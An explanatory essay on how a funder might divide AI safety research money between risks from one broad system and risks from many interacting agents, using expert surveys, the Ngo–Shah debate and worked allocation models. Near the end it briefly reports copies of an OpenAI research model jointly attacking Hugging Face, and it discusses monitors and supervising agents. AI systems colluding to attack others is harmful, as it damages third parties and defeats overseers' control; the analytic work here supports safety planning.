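The participants also rated their concern about various scenarios for the next 30 years. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. These percentages count worried people and do not measure expected harm, so they do not establish that safety researchers should leave misalignment for later. Someone can be extremely concerned both about false videos, which are certain to appear, and about a disaster with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

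Answers also depend heavily on the form of the question. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher in the other 97% could still give extinction a 10% chance. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of participants wanted more research on AI safety, but a funder can't learn from that figure which kind to fund.

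### Experts on risks and on research topics

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their ratings, a procedure known as the Delphi method. For each risk, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy.

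Two risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and competition, in which companies or countries race to release AI before it is safe. The experts put the chance of catastrophe if current practices continued at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. Because one risk comes from what a system can do and the other from pressure on the people who build it, the ratings don't favour making individual models safe over changing the conditions in which developers work.

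However, the categories don't separate broad systems from groups of systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misaligned AI and from people who misuse it. The categories also probably overlap a lot, so a funder who added up the 24 figures would count the same cyberattack several times. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be above 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

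One panellist, worried about groups of agents, asked in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* who could audit 100 or 200 linked agents spread across the United States, Europe and Asia. Within a year, about 1,200 agents had shared a message board inside a single company. But the panel did not agree on what mattered most. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

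*Expert Survey*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is closer to what a funder needs because its questions are about research. The team invited 515 specialists, mainly people who had written important papers on each topic, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated topics from 1 to 5 on two statements: that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The team multiplied each topic's two average ratings to get its "promise" score.

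All the topics on interactions between agents ranked in the top 30 of 105, and the survey recommends that funders pay for places to test groups of agents. But only six or seven people rated each of the leading multi-agent topics. Methods for measuring groups of agents ranked seventh, with a score of 18.35. If one of the topic's seven raters had rated its importance 3 instead of 5, its score would have fallen to 17.16 and its rank to about 14th. The survey also gives two figures for the tractability of multi-agent security, 4.00 and 4.14, and using the higher one would move that topic from eighth place to sixth.

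The specialists also chose which subjects to rate, so people who study groups of agents probably supplied most of the ratings for that subject. The ratings measure agreement rather than risk, so a topic rated 4 ("agree") would not necessarily prevent twice as much harm as one rated 2 ("disagree"). The ranking is a reasonable guide to which proposals deserve a closer look, but it is much too rough to determine a budget.

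Even a precise percentage may not be the probability a funder wants. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a probability, then reworded it after readers objected. An expert would answer 23% if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", but also if they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would.

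### From beliefs to priorities

A funder can combine beliefs about danger with beliefs about research in a simple formula:

value of effort = p × c × f

Here p is the chance that a situation arises, c is the chance of catastrophe if it does, and f is the fraction of that risk the effort would remove. For example, if there is a 40% chance that groups of agents come to run most businesses and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they do, an effort that removes a tenth of that risk would lower the overall chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1).

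Ngo used this kind of reasoning against Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He argued that technical researchers should concentrate on agents with unbounded goals even if Drexler was right that services would come first. He expected somebody to build such agents eventually, and thought they would overtake the services because they would be more efficiently structured internally and try harder to improve themselves. He also doubted that governments could cooperate well enough to prevent this. Of the main claims in his essay, he was least confident in this one.

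Ngo's first example compares a 50% risk with a 5% risk. Removing 10% of the larger risk lowers it by 5 percentage points, while removing 90% of the smaller one lowers it by only 4.5. A modest improvement on a large danger can therefore reduce risk more than nearly eliminating a small one. Ngo used the numbers as illustrations and did not claim that they described unified agents and services.

The example also leaves out cost. If the first project cost $10 million and the second $2 million, the first would save half a point per million dollars and the second 2.25 points. Ngo allowed for this by adding that research on services should not be the main focus unless it was significantly more tractable. Much of the argument depends on that condition, but he gave no estimate of how tractable either kind of research was.

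Ngo gave his second example in a discussion with Shah. If unified agents are ten times as dangerous as services, he wrote, they are the larger threat once the chance that somebody builds them exceeds 10%. If services are certain to arrive and carry a risk of d, and p is the probability that somebody builds unified agents, then the overall risk from unified agents is p × 10d, which exceeds d when p exceeds 10%. If the danger from services matters only when nobody builds unified agents, the comparison is between p × 10d and (1 − p) × d, and the threshold drops to one in 11, or about 9%.

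### Shah's replies

Shah accepted the arithmetic but thought it gave the wrong impression. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so unified agents can be ten times as dangerous as services only if services carry a risk of 10% or less. Anyone who says unified agents are ten times as dangerous is therefore also claiming that services are fairly safe. Somebody like Dai would reject that claim, because he expected the dangerous services to arrive first.

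He also objected to the word "eventually". Shah expected most research to help either if unified agents arrive first or if services do, but not in both cases. A researcher should therefore ask how likely it is that the one their work is designed for comes first. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody eventually builds unified agents, but only a 20% chance that they arrive before services. Research designed for agents arriving first would then have a 20% chance of being useful. If services arrive first, people could use them to contain or supervise any later agents, which Shah thought much more likely to work than supervising agents without services.

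Shah next replied that people understand unlikely situations badly, so research on them is more likely to be misguided. In the formula, f tends to fall when p does. This weakens any argument that an improbable outcome deserves work because it would be terrible. Shah admitted that the point applied to AI safety as a whole, and he expected most research in the field to turn out useless for this reason.

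Finally, he pointed out that Ngo had compared only the importance of the two problems. Far fewer people were working on services, so the next researcher might achieve more there. Someone can argue for more work on a subject without believing that it is the most important one. Drexler likewise wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that the picture of a single superintelligent agent had "skewed the balance of alignment research".

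Shah's replies about importance and neglect hold up well. His claim that research helps in only one of the two worlds is now weaker, because companies sell services that run on broad models and also use those models as agents. A method that finds a hidden goal in such a model would be useful whether the model runs a service or acts as an agent. This also strengthens Ngo's argument, since work prompted by fear of a unified agent is less likely to be wasted if that agent never arrives.

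### Diminishing returns

The formula treats each project separately. A funder who ranked projects only by danger might give everything to the largest risk, which would be a mistake if the best ideas get money first and later projects achieve less. Saeri and colleagues mention ISO 31000, a risk-management standard that advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. A small invented example shows when that advice is right.

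Suppose a broad system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, interactions among many systems carry a 5% risk, and a funder has 100 units of effort. Spending x units on a risk removes a fraction k × ln(1 + x) of it, where ln is the natural logarithm and k measures tractability, which we assume is the same for both risks. The first 9 units spent on a risk then reduce it as much as the next 90.

If x units go to the larger risk and y to the smaller, one more unit is worth about 20k/(1 + x) points on the larger and 5k/(1 + y) on the smaller. The funder should move effort from one to the other until these are equal, which gives

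1 + x = 4(1 + y), with x + y = 100.

The solution is x = 80.6 and y = 19.4, close to the 80 and 20 that the proportional rule gives. The value of k does not affect the split as long as it is the same for both risks. To show what is at stake, the table sets k at 0.1, so 100 units spent on one risk would remove 46% of it.

| Units on the larger risk | Units on the smaller risk | Total reduction in the two risks |
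|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 9.2 points |
| 90 | 10 | 10.2 points |
| 80.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 points |
| 70 | 30 | 10.2 points |
| 50 | 50 | 9.8 points |
| 0 | 100 | 2.3 points |

Spending everything on the larger risk is worse than dividing the money equally, even when that risk is four times as great. The total also changes very little as spending on the larger risk goes from 70 to 90 units, so a funder who somewhat misjudged the sizes of the two risks would lose almost nothing. This tolerance for error is useful because experts disagree so much.

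The best split depends on the ratio between the two risks, not their absolute size. If a funder used means instead of medians and both estimates doubled, the best split would stay the same, but the case for spending more than 100 units in total would be stronger.

Tractability changes the split as much as danger does. If k is twice as high for the smaller risk, the effective ratio falls from 4:1 to 2:1, and the funder should spend 67 units on the larger risk and 33 on the smaller. If k is four times as high, the two should get equal amounts. The proportional rule is therefore right only when the problems are about equally tractable and returns diminish in roughly this way. Some research has a minimum useful size, so its returns don't follow this pattern. If a realistic test market for AI agents cost 30 units and anything less achieved nothing, a grant of 19.4 units would be wasted.

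### Neglect

The example assumes nobody has done any work yet. Suppose other funders have already spent 95 units on the larger risk and 5 on the smaller. An extra unit is then worth 20k/96 points on the larger risk and 5k/6 on the smaller, which is four times as much. The smaller risk remains the better choice until total spending on it reaches 23 units. A new funder with 18 units or fewer should therefore spend all of them on the smaller risk, even though it still considers the larger one four times as serious.

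A funder with another 100 units should divide them differently. The best division of all 200 units is 160.6 for the larger risk and 39.4 for the smaller, so 65.6 of the new units should go to the larger risk and 34.4 to the smaller. Advice for a small charity may therefore be wrong for a government, even if the two agree about the dangers.

Silva's count of safety papers suggests that groups of agents are neglected in this way, though the count probably missed some work that a funder should include, such as economists' studies of pricing programs. If able researchers have tried a subject and given up, k is low and the neglect is partly justified.

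### Timing

A danger that arrives sooner leaves less time to prepare for it, but the dates are as uncertain as the risks. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The same survey's even-chance date for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098. The two descriptions sound nearly the same, but a funder would have 16 years to prepare under the first and 72 under the second. The gap was wider in the previous round, when Korzekwa and colleagues reported dates of 2047 and 2116.

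Forecasts about narrower abilities differ less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put the even chance at 2028, and the public put it at 2037. On the first two estimates, research that takes five years would finish too late to shape the first broad agents with that ability.

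Work done too early can also lose its value. Suppose the larger risk is 20 years away and half of what researchers learn about it now will be obsolete by then, while work on the smaller risk keeps its full value. The larger risk then counts for 10 points instead of 20, and the best split for this year's 100 units is 67 and 33. The funder might reasonably save some of the money for later, when people know more about the systems they have to control. However, some preparation, such as training specialists or persuading governments to agree on limits, cannot be left until late.

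The order of arrival also matters because, if groups of limited agents come first, work on monitoring them could provide tools and institutions for controlling a more powerful system later. In the formula, part of the money spent on the earlier danger would then also count as spending on the later one.

### Work that serves both cases

Work that reduces both risks avoids the hardest choices between them. *Expert Survey* ranked tools for overseeing and monitoring agents fourth, and nine people rated that topic, more than rated either of the leading multi-agent topics. A monitor that checks actions before an agent carries them out could stop one misaligned agent or many agents attacking together. Protecting models from theft and investigating accidents also help in both cases.

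General methods are often weaker than specialised ones. Suppose shared work is half as effective against each risk as work aimed at that risk alone. It acts on all 25 points of risk, so it counts for 12.5 points, compared with 20 for work on the larger risk and 5 for work on the smaller. If the effects add up, which is roughly true when each removes a small part of the danger, the best division of the 100 units is about 54 for the larger risk, 13 for the smaller and 33 for shared work. If shared work were as effective as specialised work, it should get half the budget.

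Few methods work equally well in both cases, though. A monitor that looks for forbidden actions would miss pricing programs that keep prices high, because their owners want them to set prices. A funder should ask which failures a method would catch, and not count it as shared work merely because it applies to all agents.

Some projects reduce one risk and increase the other. Training agents to cooperate could prevent the kind of confusion that left simulated cars blocking an ambulance. But OpenAI had trained its research model to collaborate, and copies of that model then attacked Hugging Face together. Suppose a project cuts the 5% risk by a fifth and raises the 20% risk by a twentieth. Each change is 1 percentage point, so the two cancel out, but someone who looked only at groups of agents would consider the project a success.

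### When the estimates disagree

Averaging expert opinions can produce a plan that few of the experts would choose. Suppose half of them put the risk from a single broad system at 20% and the risk from many systems at 5%, and the other half reverse those figures. The first group would spend 80.6 units on the single system, the second would spend 19.4 on it, and a funder who averaged their estimates would spend 50 on it.

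With k again at 0.1, the equal split removes 9.8 points of risk whichever group is right. Following one group removes 10.3 points if that group is right but only 8.2 if it is wrong. The equal split is therefore better for someone who cannot tell which group to believe, because diminishing returns make the loss from following the wrong group larger than the gain from following the right one.

The funder could also pay to find out which group is right. A study that settled the matter would be worth up to 18 of the 100 units, since 82 units spent on the right split remove as much risk as 100 spent equally. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett drew a similar conclusion from their results and recommended more work on how likely the different scenarios are. Real studies would rarely settle the matter, so they are worth less. A study that didn't change the funder's spending would be worth nothing for this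 purpose. An experiment comparing one agent with many copies on the same tasks might be worth funding, because the result could change the budget in either direction.
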